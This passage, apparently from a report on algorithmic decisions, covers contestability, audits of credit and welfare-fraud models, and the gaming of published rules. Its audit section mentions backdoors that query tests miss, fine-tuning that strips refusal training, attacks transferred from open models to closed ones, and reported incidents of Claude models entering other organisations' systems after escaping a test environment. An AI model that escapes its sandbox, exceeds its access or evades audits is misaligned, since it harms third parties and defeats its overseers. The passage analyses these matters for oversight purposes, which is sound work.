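Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk AI systems that the Act lists, including those that assess creditworthiness. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a person makes the final decision, so a lender could not avoid it by adding a credit officer. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It also depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the July 2026 amendment postponed.

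| | GDPR, Article 15 | American credit law | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the decision be automated? | Yes, fully | No | No, but it must be based on a high-risk AI system's output |
| What must the explanation contain? | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The principal reasons | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Does it apply to credit now? | Yes | Yes | High-risk rules for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027 |

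A lender could comply with all of these laws and still leave the applicant unable to tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

### Changing the facts or challenging the decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two things she might want. Recourse means changing her circumstances to get a better decision. It assumes the refusal was correct because she would probably have defaulted, and aims to make her someone who will repay. Contestability means being able to get the refusal reversed by showing that she would have repaid without any such change, or that the lender had no good grounds for thinking she wouldn't.

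Most disputes never reach a court, so Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that a lender should accept by its own standards. They compare three versions of the decision:

by the outcome: lend if the applicant will in fact repay

by the evidence: lend if p(x) > τ

by the lender's model: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x stands for the applicant's true features, and p(x) is the real chance that someone with those features will repay. The threshold τ reflects how much risk the lender accepts. The lender does not know p or x, so it uses its model's estimate, p̂, and the features in its records, x̃. A refusal can be wrong because the records are false, because the estimate is off, or because the features leave out something important.

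They then define four levels of contestability, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Level | What the applicant can show |
|---|---|
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some case close to hers |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes the wrong decision in some case close to hers |
| Epistemic contestability | Her own true features did not justify the decision |
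| Normative contestability | The decision was wrong about her, because she would have repaid |

Only the last two are grounds for reversing the decision to refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations, LIME and similar methods can give her only the first two.

### Why explanations reveal only an error nearby

Selbst and Barocas suggested that explanations help people contest decisions by letting them compare a model's rules with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this on a standard dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. Their decision tree, trained with no limit on its depth, rejected an applicant's request to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted a request for 1,382 from the same person. The explanation method LIME also indicated that asking for more improved the applicant's chances.

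Most people would find that absurd. If they are right that two such similar applications deserve the same answer, the tree made a mistake in one of the two cases, but the explanation does not show which. Perhaps it should have refused both. This tree is an extreme example, since it was right about only 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%. But the same difficulty can arise with a better model.

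In an example adapted from theirs, applicants differ only in a number x between 0 and 1, which is also their real chance of repaying, and the lender wants to lend only to people whose chance is above 0.5. The model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, so the lender refuses her. Another with x = 0.26 gets 0.52 and receives the loan. The first applicant can rightly complain that the model treats two similar people differently, but refusing her was correct because her real chance of repaying is only 0.20. The mistake was lending to the second applicant, whose real chance is 0.26.

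A LIME explanation can prove even less. For an applicant with x = 0.60, LIME would correctly show that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the real chance of repaying increases. The model's estimates near 0.60 are therefore wrong, but everyone there should get a loan and does.

The invented lender's formula raises the same problem. The refused applicant scores 47, while an otherwise identical applicant with a desktop computer scores 53 and gets a loan. If devices have nothing to do with repayment, the lender has misjudged one of them. Giving everyone three points in place of the desktop term would raise the refused applicant to 50 and get her the loan, but giving everyone two would leave both applicants with 49, and both would be refused. So even if awarding six points for a desktop is absurd, that alone does not show that she deserved the loan.

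This argument covers only errors of prediction. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections, such as that a lender should not consider a certain feature at all. An applicant who makes such an objection may not need to prove that she would have repaid the loan.

### Three kinds of evidence for reversal

The clearest ground for reversing a decision is an incorrect feature value. If the missed payment was recorded in error, the applicant's true score is 55, and the refusal should be reversed. The lender can hardly reject that result without doubting its own formula.

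An error in the data does not always prove the decision wrong. If the lender had recorded her income as €30,000 when it was €33,000, the correct score would be 48.5 and the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and test a limited number of alternative inputs on the model. Access to the data has to come first, because if the lender told her only that she needed another €6,000 of income, she would have no reason to suspect that it had a false missed payment on file. Some errors are in records that applicants never see, such as a court judgment against someone with the same name.

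The second kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally good models about the same person. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices that nobody has a reason to make one way or another, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 accept her. If she should have got the loan, 60 models are wrong, and if she should not, 40 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general:

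chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share that accept and the share that refuse

This is a good reason for the lender to review the refusal, but it is weaker grounds for reversal than a false record. The lower bound can never exceed 50%, so it cannot show that the refusal was more likely wrong than right. It is also the same whether the lender's model is in the majority or the minority. If 90 of the 100 models accept her and the lender uses one of the ten that don't, the bound is 10%, the same as if 90 refused her. Most people would think she had a much better case in the first situation. Justifying that view requires assuming that the majority of models is usually right about people like her, which the theorem does not assume.

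The third kind is overruling evidence, meaning facts outside the model's features that would change the decision. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she might produce dated drafts. The applicant might produce proof of savings or a guarantor. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They prove that adding features never raises the average error rate of the best possible decisions.

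In practice, the lender has no model that includes whatever evidence an applicant might send, so someone has to judge how much that evidence should count. Applicants will also send only evidence that helps them, which the theorem does not account for. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the result will often be a negotiation. They think lenders should be most willing to listen when their model predicts poorly or its prediction for the applicant is uncertain.

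Overruling evidence could be particularly useful against a proxy. If the desktop term stands in for savings, an applicant who proves she has savings has given the lender the fact it was trying to guess, and her phone should no longer count against her. But nobody knows what the desktop term stands in for. If it stands in for steady employment, her bank statement is irrelevant. A non-intuitive feature is therefore harder to contest than an ordinary one, even after the lender discloses it, because the applicant can't tell what evidence would rebut it.

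Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to all this evidence. Their case is strong for the data, which Article 15 expressly covers. Article 22 also gives people the right to express their point of view, which would mean little if they could not submit new facts. Their argument is more ambitious when they derive access to test queries and information about competing models from the right to an explanation. The Austrian ruling allows a company to explain how a change in the data would have affected the result, but it does not require the company to test changes the person chooses, and it does not mention competing models. Freiesleben and colleagues also admit that training and checking enough of these models would be expensive.

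### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also criticize counterfactual explanations but want to modify them. They set a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues. In their view, information makes a decision contestable if it reveals a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the borrower who would have done better by asking for more money has a good case, since a lender should want to know why its model behaves that way.

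People might contest a decision on several grounds, including discrimination. A rejected job applicant has grounds to demand a review if the employer's model would have offered him an interview had he been white. He does not have to prove that he was the best candidate. But methods that search for counterfactuals usually look for small changes that the person can make, and people cannot change their race. An explanation designed to show people how to get a better result is therefore likely to omit the fact that matters most for challenging the decision.

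Checking each suspicious feature separately may not be enough either. A model might reject an applicant who is neither white nor male, and still reject her if she were white or male, but accept her if she were both. With ten features that have one alternative value each, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test. A company that chooses which results to disclose can leave out the embarrassing ones without lying.

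A counterfactual may also be useful only to someone with the right background knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient, apparently because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. The usual pattern does not apply to him because he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause an excess of iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, the prediction would be different" helps him only if he knows about iron, fatigue and his own condition. Huang and Grote also consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to catch clerical errors, and would rather have a bank ask its customers to check their records.

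Huang and Grote mainly propose letting the person choose the questions. She could put altered cases to the model and see what it decided, so the company would no longer control which counterfactuals she saw. The number of queries has to be limited because answers can reveal private information or allow someone to reconstruct the model. She would also get a summary of the features that matter most to the model in general, and help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and earlier disputes. The case worker is the expensive part, but Huang and Grote have a good reason for including one. The person may need help seeing which facts matter, just as a patient who knows her own life better than any doctor may still need the doctor to ask about the thing causing her headache.

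Huang and Grote present this as a pragmatic suggestion and have not tested whether it would help people find more errors. It would work well for the bank's false record of a missed payment. The applicant would see a missed payment she did not recognise and have the model score her again without it. The new score would be 55, and a letter from the bank admitting its mistake would complete her case.

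It would work less well for the phone. One query would show that she would have got the loan if she had applied from a desktop computer, but that helps only if lenders are not allowed to consider devices. She might suspect that the device is a proxy for a legally protected trait, such as age. To show that, she would need to know how the lender had treated hundreds of older and younger applicants, which she could not learn by asking about her own case.

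## What must an outside examiner be able to see?

The refused applicant suspected that the lender's desktop term was a proxy for age, but she could not test that from her own case, though an auditor might be able to. An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated requirements, and what it can find depends heavily on what the auditor can see. The auditor might know only that the system exists, or might also be able to read documents about its design, run test cases through it, inspect its internals and training data, or examine records of what happened to the people it was used to assess.

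Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that submitting inputs to a system and observing its outputs is not enough for a serious audit. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading language models could do little else.

### Knowing that the system exists

The Dutch government runs a public register, the Algorithm Register, of the algorithms its agencies use. The entry for Smart Check, a system Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications, appears under *Researchworthiness*. It gives the system's purpose, a contact address, the city's impact assessments and the fact that the system is no longer in use. With this information, a reader can ask the city whether it should score welfare applicants at all, but can't tell whether the scores were accurate or fair.

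A register also doesn't show people whether a system has assessed them, and someone who doesn't know that can hardly complain about it. Outside auditors who examined Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model in 2021 criticized it partly because residents could not find out whether it had flagged them, according to a story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

### Reading how the developers made their choices

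When people cannot judge a rule by intuition, as with the six points for a desktop computer, Selbst and Barocas propose examining the process that produced it. Developers would have to record what they were trying to achieve, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them and how the institution uses the results.

The choice of target, for example, rarely shows in the finished model. A lender that wants few defaults will train its model to predict default, while one that wants profit may train it to predict profit per applicant. Both lenders could honestly call the result a credit score, even though a borrower who often pays late and owes a fee each time may score badly with the first and well with the second.

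The same prediction can also serve different policies. One bank might automatically refuse anyone with a predicted default risk above 50%, while a credit union sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender could use identical predictions to find people in poorly served neighbourhoods who will accept a high interest rate. Selbst and Barocas point out that anyone can see what is wrong with the lender's policy without looking at the model. They give the real example of Chicago, which sought funding for a list of the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime by promising that those people would get more social services, but ended up using the list only for surveillance.

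Selbst and Barocas show what documents would add by imagining a lawsuit over a credit model that uses social media data and refuses black applicants more often than white ones. The lender's engineer cannot say why the data predict default. If the law accepted only intuitive reasons, the lender would lose at that point. With records of how the model was developed, the engineer might show that her team had tested it with and without the social media data, and that including the data had reduced the racial gap. Or the records might show that more intuitive features would have worked as well but were very expensive to collect. They think the first reason is plainly worth hearing and the second is harder to judge. The same records would also help the applicants, since they list the alternatives the lender could have used.

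The hypothetical lender's file might show that the lender tried deleting the desktop term and found four more errors per thousand loans. People can argue about whether that is a good enough reason to keep the term. The file might instead show that nobody tried deleting it, which would be evidence of carelessness. Selbst and Barocas accept, though, that some models will be hard to judge even with complete documents.

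Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, compares developing a model to rulemaking by government agencies. A legislature sets a goal, an agency turns it into criteria, and officials apply the criteria to individual cases. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and explain the basis of the final version. A court can strike down an arbitrary rule. The people who delegated the work need the agency's explanations to check that it did what they wanted, and the officials who apply a rule need them to coordinate with the people who wrote it.

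Strandburg argues that explaining the explainable parts of a model's design and use will serve many of the same purposes. But with an inscrutable model, it is harder to assess whether the criteria will work for unusual cases or in new situations, and harder for data scientists and subject experts to understand each other. That understanding mattered in the pneumonia project, where doctors could correct the asthma rule only after they had seen it. The parallel with an agency's rules is also inexact. An agency that sets an income limit can say why it chose that limit and not a slightly higher one, but the developer of a neural network has no such reason for any particular weight and can defend only the procedure that produced it.

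### Documents written for show

A company that knows outsiders will read its documents has an incentive to write them to look good. It could run ten tests and file only the three that went well, or write its reasons for a decision after someone complains. Casper and colleagues call this cosmetic compliance, and warn that a poor audit can be worse than none because it leads people to trust a system on false grounds.

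This is a strong objection to relying on documents alone, but it is weaker when the examiner can compare them with something the company did not write for her. If the lender claims to have tested the formula without the desktop term, an auditor with the loan data can repeat the test in an afternoon. In a lawsuit, lawyers can question the engineers under oath about what they tried. Requiring the records in advance also makes it harder for the company to invent a reason later. Casper and colleagues think that developers who expect such scrutiny will take fewer risks.

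A conscientious developer can record every choice accurately and still produce a model that fails, so an examiner also has to look at what the model does.

### Putting cases to the system

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a model as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries provide evidence about the actual system, let the auditor invent new cases during the audit, and work for any type of model. They also expose less than stronger forms of access. An auditor who sent the lender 1,000 applications twice, once from a phone and once from a desktop, would quickly discover the six points.

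The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor queries the same version the company uses, with the same settings.

Finding the desktop term is easy because it affects every application. A fault that affects only a few cases is much harder to find. If it appears in a share r of all cases and the auditor tries n cases at random, her chance of seeing it at least once is:

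1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Share of cases with the fault | Chance that 1,000 random queries find it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

A fault that affects one user in a million would still occur about once a day in a system that answers a million people a day. Random queries would rarely find such a fault, so auditors concentrate on cases they think will cause trouble. This works well only for faults they can imagine. Casper and colleagues cite research in which tests of this kind missed backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only when a certain phrase or pattern appears.

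Queries can also mislead an auditor. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased, and a developer who knows the test in advance can adjust the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the problem. From queries alone, the auditor also can't tell whether a language model refused a dangerous request or a separate filter blocked the answer, a difference that matters a great deal if someone can remove the filter.

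Even complete answers to every query would leave some questions open. An auditor could have learned from queries that the pneumonia model gave asthmatic patients a low risk, but not that intensive care was the reason.

### Looking inside, and at the training data

An auditor with access to a network's internals can calculate which small changes to an input push the output towards a failure, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, by working them out this way on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. An auditor with full access could work out such attacks on the closed model directly.

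An outside examiner can train the model a little further. Developers train language models to withhold harmful knowledge, but the knowledge often remains, and researchers have found that a small number of harmful examples can undo nearly all of the restraint. Queries might never reveal this weakness, which matters most for models whose weights are public or whose customers can train them further.

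Casper and colleagues also make a more ambitious claim, that examining a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Queries can reveal a fault but can never prove that there isn't one. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a language model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics could query it for weeks, find no example, and still be unsure. She would have better evidence that it treats conservative and liberal users alike if she could show that nothing in its internal activity distinguishes them. The logic is sound, but the evidence is only as good as the tool used to search that activity, and a weak probe may miss a distinction that is there. Given the doubts about sparse autoencoders since 2025, auditors probably should not expect much reassurance of this kind yet. Casper and colleagues themselves describe a gap between what auditors need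 and what the available tools can do.

Examining the training data reveals different faults. An auditor who opened the lender's files would notice that the defaulters' names were in capital letters, which no number of ordinary queries would reveal, and could also see which groups were missing. Researchers who examined large public collections of training images found hateful and sexual material, including images of child abuse, that earlier users had overlooked. Inspecting data has limits too, since nobody reading the lists of numbers in the owl experiments would have found the preference they carried.

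### Records of decisions and outcomes

The suspicion about age requires records of real decisions. Suppose the lender approved 150 of its last 200 applicants aged 40 or over, which is 75%, and 108 of its last 200 younger applicants, which is 54%. Auditors often compare two such rates by dividing the lower by the higher:

impact ratio = 54% / 75% = 0.72

The auditor then rescores the same 400 people, giving everyone three points in place of the desktop term. Now 140 of the older applicants (70%) and 126 of the younger ones (63%) pass, and the ratio rises to 0.90. The desktop term therefore accounts for much of the gap. She needed both the records and the formula to establish this, because the records alone would not have shown which feature was responsible.

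The lender can partly defend the gap if younger borrowers default more often than older ones with the same score. But it has no repayment records for the people it refused, so an auditor could ask it to approve a small random sample of them and track whether they repay. This costs money but provides evidence that documents and queries cannot.

### Rotterdam's suspicion machine

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. PS News (2023) reports that the city trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations. The model used 315 features to give each of about 30,000 recipients a risk score. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, these features ranged from a person's address to mental health history and hobbies.

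Auditors' criticism led the city to pause the model in 2021. They had warned that some of the data risked producing biased results, and journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later tested whether it did. The journalists had negotiated for the model under freedom-of-information law, and Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that the city then accidentally sent them the training data. They rebuilt the system and ran it. In an account republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, they reported that it was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who looked at the results, told them that it was essentially "random guessing" (quoted in Lighthouse Reports, 2023).

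Her verdict is more damaging than the finding of bias. A city might try to justify unequal treatment by pointing to the fraud it catches, but that defence fails if choosing people at random would have worked about as well. The training data also covered only people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, so the model had no information about fraud among everyone else.

The journalists got this far partly through luck. The reporter Todd Feathers observes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) that most municipalities disclose much less.

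### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to avoid such a disaster. According to Trouw, a Dutch newspaper that investigated the city's Smart Check project with Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review, the city ruled out secrecy and biased algorithms from the start. Under the existing procedure, staff looked for mistakes in welfare applications and passed doubtful ones to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports explains that Smart Check was meant to take over that first screening. It used municipal records such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and previous claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*.

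The model was an explainable boosting machine, a readable additive model, with only 15 features and no sensitive ones such as nationality. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Amsterdam had trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The first version unfairly targeted migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's summary, *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. To remove the bias, the developers gave some past cases more weight than others in the training data. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead, and the city gave up the project.

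An examiner who read only the documents would have been impressed. The city had carried out data protection and human rights assessments, chosen a readable model and corrected the bias it found. The remaining fault appeared only in the pilot, because a correction that works on past investigations may not work on new applicants. This is the best argument for requiring records of outcomes before a system is fully deployed, and the city deserves credit for collecting them and acting on them.

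The people involved still disagreed about what the experiment meant. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's account, Paul de Koning, a consultant on the project, saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate, saw it as a threat to recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove. An audit of the model could not have settled this disagreement, because de Zwart's objection would have applied even to an accurate and unbiased model.

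### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is an attempt to make audits routine. Since July 2023, it has barred employers in the city from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity, much as in the lender example.

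In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Eighteen of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Some of the others presumably used no automated hiring tool, and some could have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers make that assessment themselves. Neither the investigators nor a job applicant could tell which employers were in each of these groups and which, if any, had broken the law.

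A New York State Comptroller audit of the law's enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that many cases really were violations. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The audits are also narrow. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.72 for women would have to publish the number but could go on using the tool. It does not require evidence that the tool identifies people who can do the job. If Rotterdam had commissioned such an audit, it would probably have learned that its model flagged men and women at different rates, but not that the flags were close to worthless. The audits do not cover age, so they would not have tested the refused applicant's suspicion even if she had been looking for work.

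Rotterdam's examiners got deep access by accident but had no authority over the city. New York's auditors have legal backing, but the law requires them to do little more than compare rates. Amsterdam's examination was the only one of the three to stop a faulty system before the city fully adopted it, and the city was one of the examiners.

### Who audits the leading AI developers?

No equivalent of the New York law applied to the companies that build large language models when Casper and colleagues wrote, and they knew only of voluntary outside audits. The research organisation METR, for example, had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic later said it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach, because getting a model to perform at its limits takes skills found mostly inside the companies. This is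 a rare admission by a developer that an outside test probably understated what its model could do.

In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) made a more general promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors that oversees the other three layers.

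The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a first board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

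Hiring an auditor is a meaningful step because an auditor with a contract can ask for things that outside researchers cannot. But the companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they have minimum standards for the controls, and they will set those standards themselves. None of the dated commitments covers what the auditors may see or publish. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." An auditor who can only query a model will have difficulty checking that.

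The incidents behind that wording show why. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The public learned of these incidents because the companies found them and chose to report them. The evidence for such events is in logs of what the models did, so only someone who can read those logs can say how many others there were.

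### What access cannot supply

Even an auditor with every kind of access can fail if the company chooses and pays her, because it can favour auditors who give lenient assessments. Casper and colleagues warn that this can start a race to the bottom in which audits become steadily less informative. In financial auditing, American law addresses the same conflict by setting rules on auditors' independence and requiring auditors of listed companies to register with a public board. No such framework covered METR's work on OpenAI and Anthropic. Casper and colleagues say that METR had a close relationship with both companies, the details of which were not public.

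Finding skilled auditors is a separate problem, because the people who best understand a leading model usually work for its developer. An auditor can ask them for help, but the more she depends on it, the more influence they have over what she finds. She also needs computing power, which is expensive, and searching for faults pays much less than selling models. Public funding would help with the cost and the dependence, although Casper and colleagues found that existing audits had relied mostly on private money.

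The auditor then needs a standard to test against. Without one, she can't judge whether the lender's ratio of 0.72 is acceptable. Under American employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. She could apply that threshold to the lender, but someone with authority would have to decide that it applies. For language models, there is less agreement about what to measure, let alone what result would be unacceptable. A company can write its own standard, which gives the auditor something to check, but if it expects to be checked, it has a reason to promise little.

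Finally, somebody must be able to act on the findings. The journalists in Rotterdam could publish what they found, but they could not order the city to stop using a model or to reopen an investigation, as a regulator or a court could. Under the accord, a committee of the company's own board is responsible for acting on the findings.

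## Does openness make a system easier to game or attack?

An auditor can keep a company's decision rule confidential, but a company that publishes the rule, or explains it to everyone it refuses, also informs people who want to exploit it. Some may game the system to get a result they don't deserve, by changing the things it measures without changing the quality those measurements are meant to reflect. Attackers look for inputs that make a model fail. Others may use a model's answers and explanations to copy it, or to learn private facts about the people in its data. Institutions that defend secrecy often cite these risks together, but each depends on different information, and one can be serious where another is negligible.

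### When people respond to the rule

Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical school that uses this pattern to choose its pupils. Books are cheap, so parents who knew the rule could buy many and leave them unread, and the number of books would no longer help the school predict which pupils will do well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

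Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a Jury, here the lender, and a Contestant, here the applicant. The lender publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. The applicant has true features x but may present different features y at a cost c(x, y). She chooses the y that makes this as large as possible:

f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than refusal, so an applicant who expects a refusal changes her features only if the cheapest change that would get her accepted costs less than 2. The lender wants its decisions to be right about applicants' true features after they have all responded this way.

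A decision-maker that publishes its rule first can allow for how people will respond. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people are qualified if their true score is 50 or more, and they can change their scores with effort. The decision-maker publishes a cut-off of 52 and gets every decision right. But people whose true score is just above 50 must then make an effort to pass, even though they were already qualified.

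The invented lender's desktop term is harder to protect. Suppose that among applicants with similar incomes and payment records, desktop users repay 95% of the time and phone users 90%, and the two groups are the same size. A lender that breaks even when 92% of borrowers repay would accept the desktop users and refuse the phone users. Once people know about the term, everyone applies from a desktop, so the lender can no longer use the device to distinguish the two groups, which together repay 92.5% of the time. The lender still makes money by accepting everyone, but only a third as much as before. If it needed 93% to break even, it would have to refuse everyone, including the people who repay 95% of the time.

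Gaming one feature, though, can reduce the lender's accuracy by no more than that feature contributed, provided that the lender notices and adjusts. When everyone uses a desktop, everyone gets the six points, and the lender can raise its pass mark from 50 to 53 to compensate. Its decisions are then the same as those of the shorter formula, which gave everyone three points in place of the desktop term and made four more errors per thousand loans than the original.

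Finding the best rule is difficult in general. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the books, where going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. On data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming. When costs are less regular, they prove that no efficient method can get reliably close to the best rule unless a famous conjecture in computer science, that P differs from NP, is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the general problem as intractable. A lender also has to know roughly what it costs people to change each feature, and it may only be able to guess.

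### Gaming, correction and improvement

If the lender instead published its missed-payment term, applicants could raise their scores by paying on time. This would also make them better borrowers, so it would not be gaming.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that a disclosure can seriously increase gaming only if four conditions hold. The system must use an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure. People must be able to change the features the disclosure reveals. The change must be worthwhile for them, and it must improve their result without making them more deserving of it.

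| Term in the loan formula | Can applicants change it cheaply? | Does the change make repayment likelier? |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Yes | No |
| Missed payments | Not past ones, but they can pay on time from now on | Probably |
| Income | Rarely, unless they lie | Yes, if the rise is real |

Only the device term meets all four conditions. Cofone and Strandburg add that people can't game their age or criminal record, or the developer's choice of training data and target. In a model with hundreds of interacting features, even someone with the full list might not know which changes would help.

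They also distinguish gaming from error correction, in which someone the system would wrongly refuse uses her knowledge of the rule to get the right result. A refused applicant who borrows a desktop computer is gaming the system if she would default and correcting its error if she would repay. At the rates above, 90 of every 100 phone users would repay. If all 100 switched to desktops and got loans, they would correct 90 wrong refusals and create 10 bad loans.

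The lender would still object. It breaks even when 92% of loans are repaid, which means that one default costs as much as 11.5 repaid loans earn. If each repaid loan earns one unit, the lender would gain 90 units from these customers and lose 115. Its objection is reasonable from its own point of view, but the 90 people who would repay, and whom it would otherwise have refused, might disagree.

### When secrecy makes a rule less accurate

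Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure what openness costs a designer by dividing the designer's losses under a transparent algorithm by the losses under a secret one. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, point out that secrecy can have a price too. People who don't know a rule still try to work it out from the results of friends and from advice online, and then respond to their guess. The price of opacity is:

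error when people respond to their guess − error when they respond to the real rule

A positive price means that secrecy made the decisions worse. This can happen even when people guess the rule almost correctly, because they change their features only as much as they think they need to. Suppose a lender expects applicants to raise their scores by a few points and sets its pass mark at 53 to allow for this. Applicants who know the mark raise their scores to 53. If they all infer that it is 52, they stop there, and the lender refuses them all because of a one-point error.

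Ghalme and colleagues simulated such responses using Hardt and colleagues' method and 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points when borrowers had seen only a few past decisions, and still by about four when each had seen 4,096. When borrowers had few examples to learn from, the secret rule refused roughly half of the qualified borrowers whom an open rule would have accepted. People with few contacts on the site suffered most. One borrower would have got her loan without changing anything, but the lender had refused nearly everyone she knew, so she altered her details and was refused as a result.

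These results apply to a lender that prepares for gaming and then hides the rule. If a lender uses an ordinary rule and applicants have no idea what it measures, they won't change their behavior in response, and this problem doesn't arise. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the rule can also reduce errors. Their test counted a decision as right if it agreed with Prosper's own risk score, so it did not measure the effect on actual repayments.

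*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a different reason why openness might help. In its model, an employer who wants to hire talented people looks at one feature that makes people more productive, such as education, and another that is only correlated with talent. While applicants don't know the employer uses the second feature, it identifies talented applicants well enough that they have little reason to invest in the first. If the employer reveals it, less talented applicants copy it with almost no effort. Talented applicants then have to get more education to stand out, and the employer ends up with more productive staff.

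The argument holds even though the employer loses all use of the correlated feature. It can be strongest when that feature was a very good predictor, because talented people were then making the least effort. But it rests on a mathematical model with two types of applicant and two features, which Wang and colleagues did not test on hiring data. In most of the conditions where the employer prefers openness, applicants would prefer secrecy, because they pay for the extra education.

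Similarly, the hope in lending is that publishing the formula would lead people to compete by paying their bills. That seems likely for some borrowers, but others miss payments because they don't have the money, and knowing the penalty would not help them.

### Telling attackers that a model has defences

People who game a lender change facts about themselves. An attacker may instead use an adversarial example, which is an input with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a model to make a mistake, such as classifying a photograph of a dog as a cat. An attacker who cannot examine the target model can prepare the altered image on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Developers can train models to resist such images.

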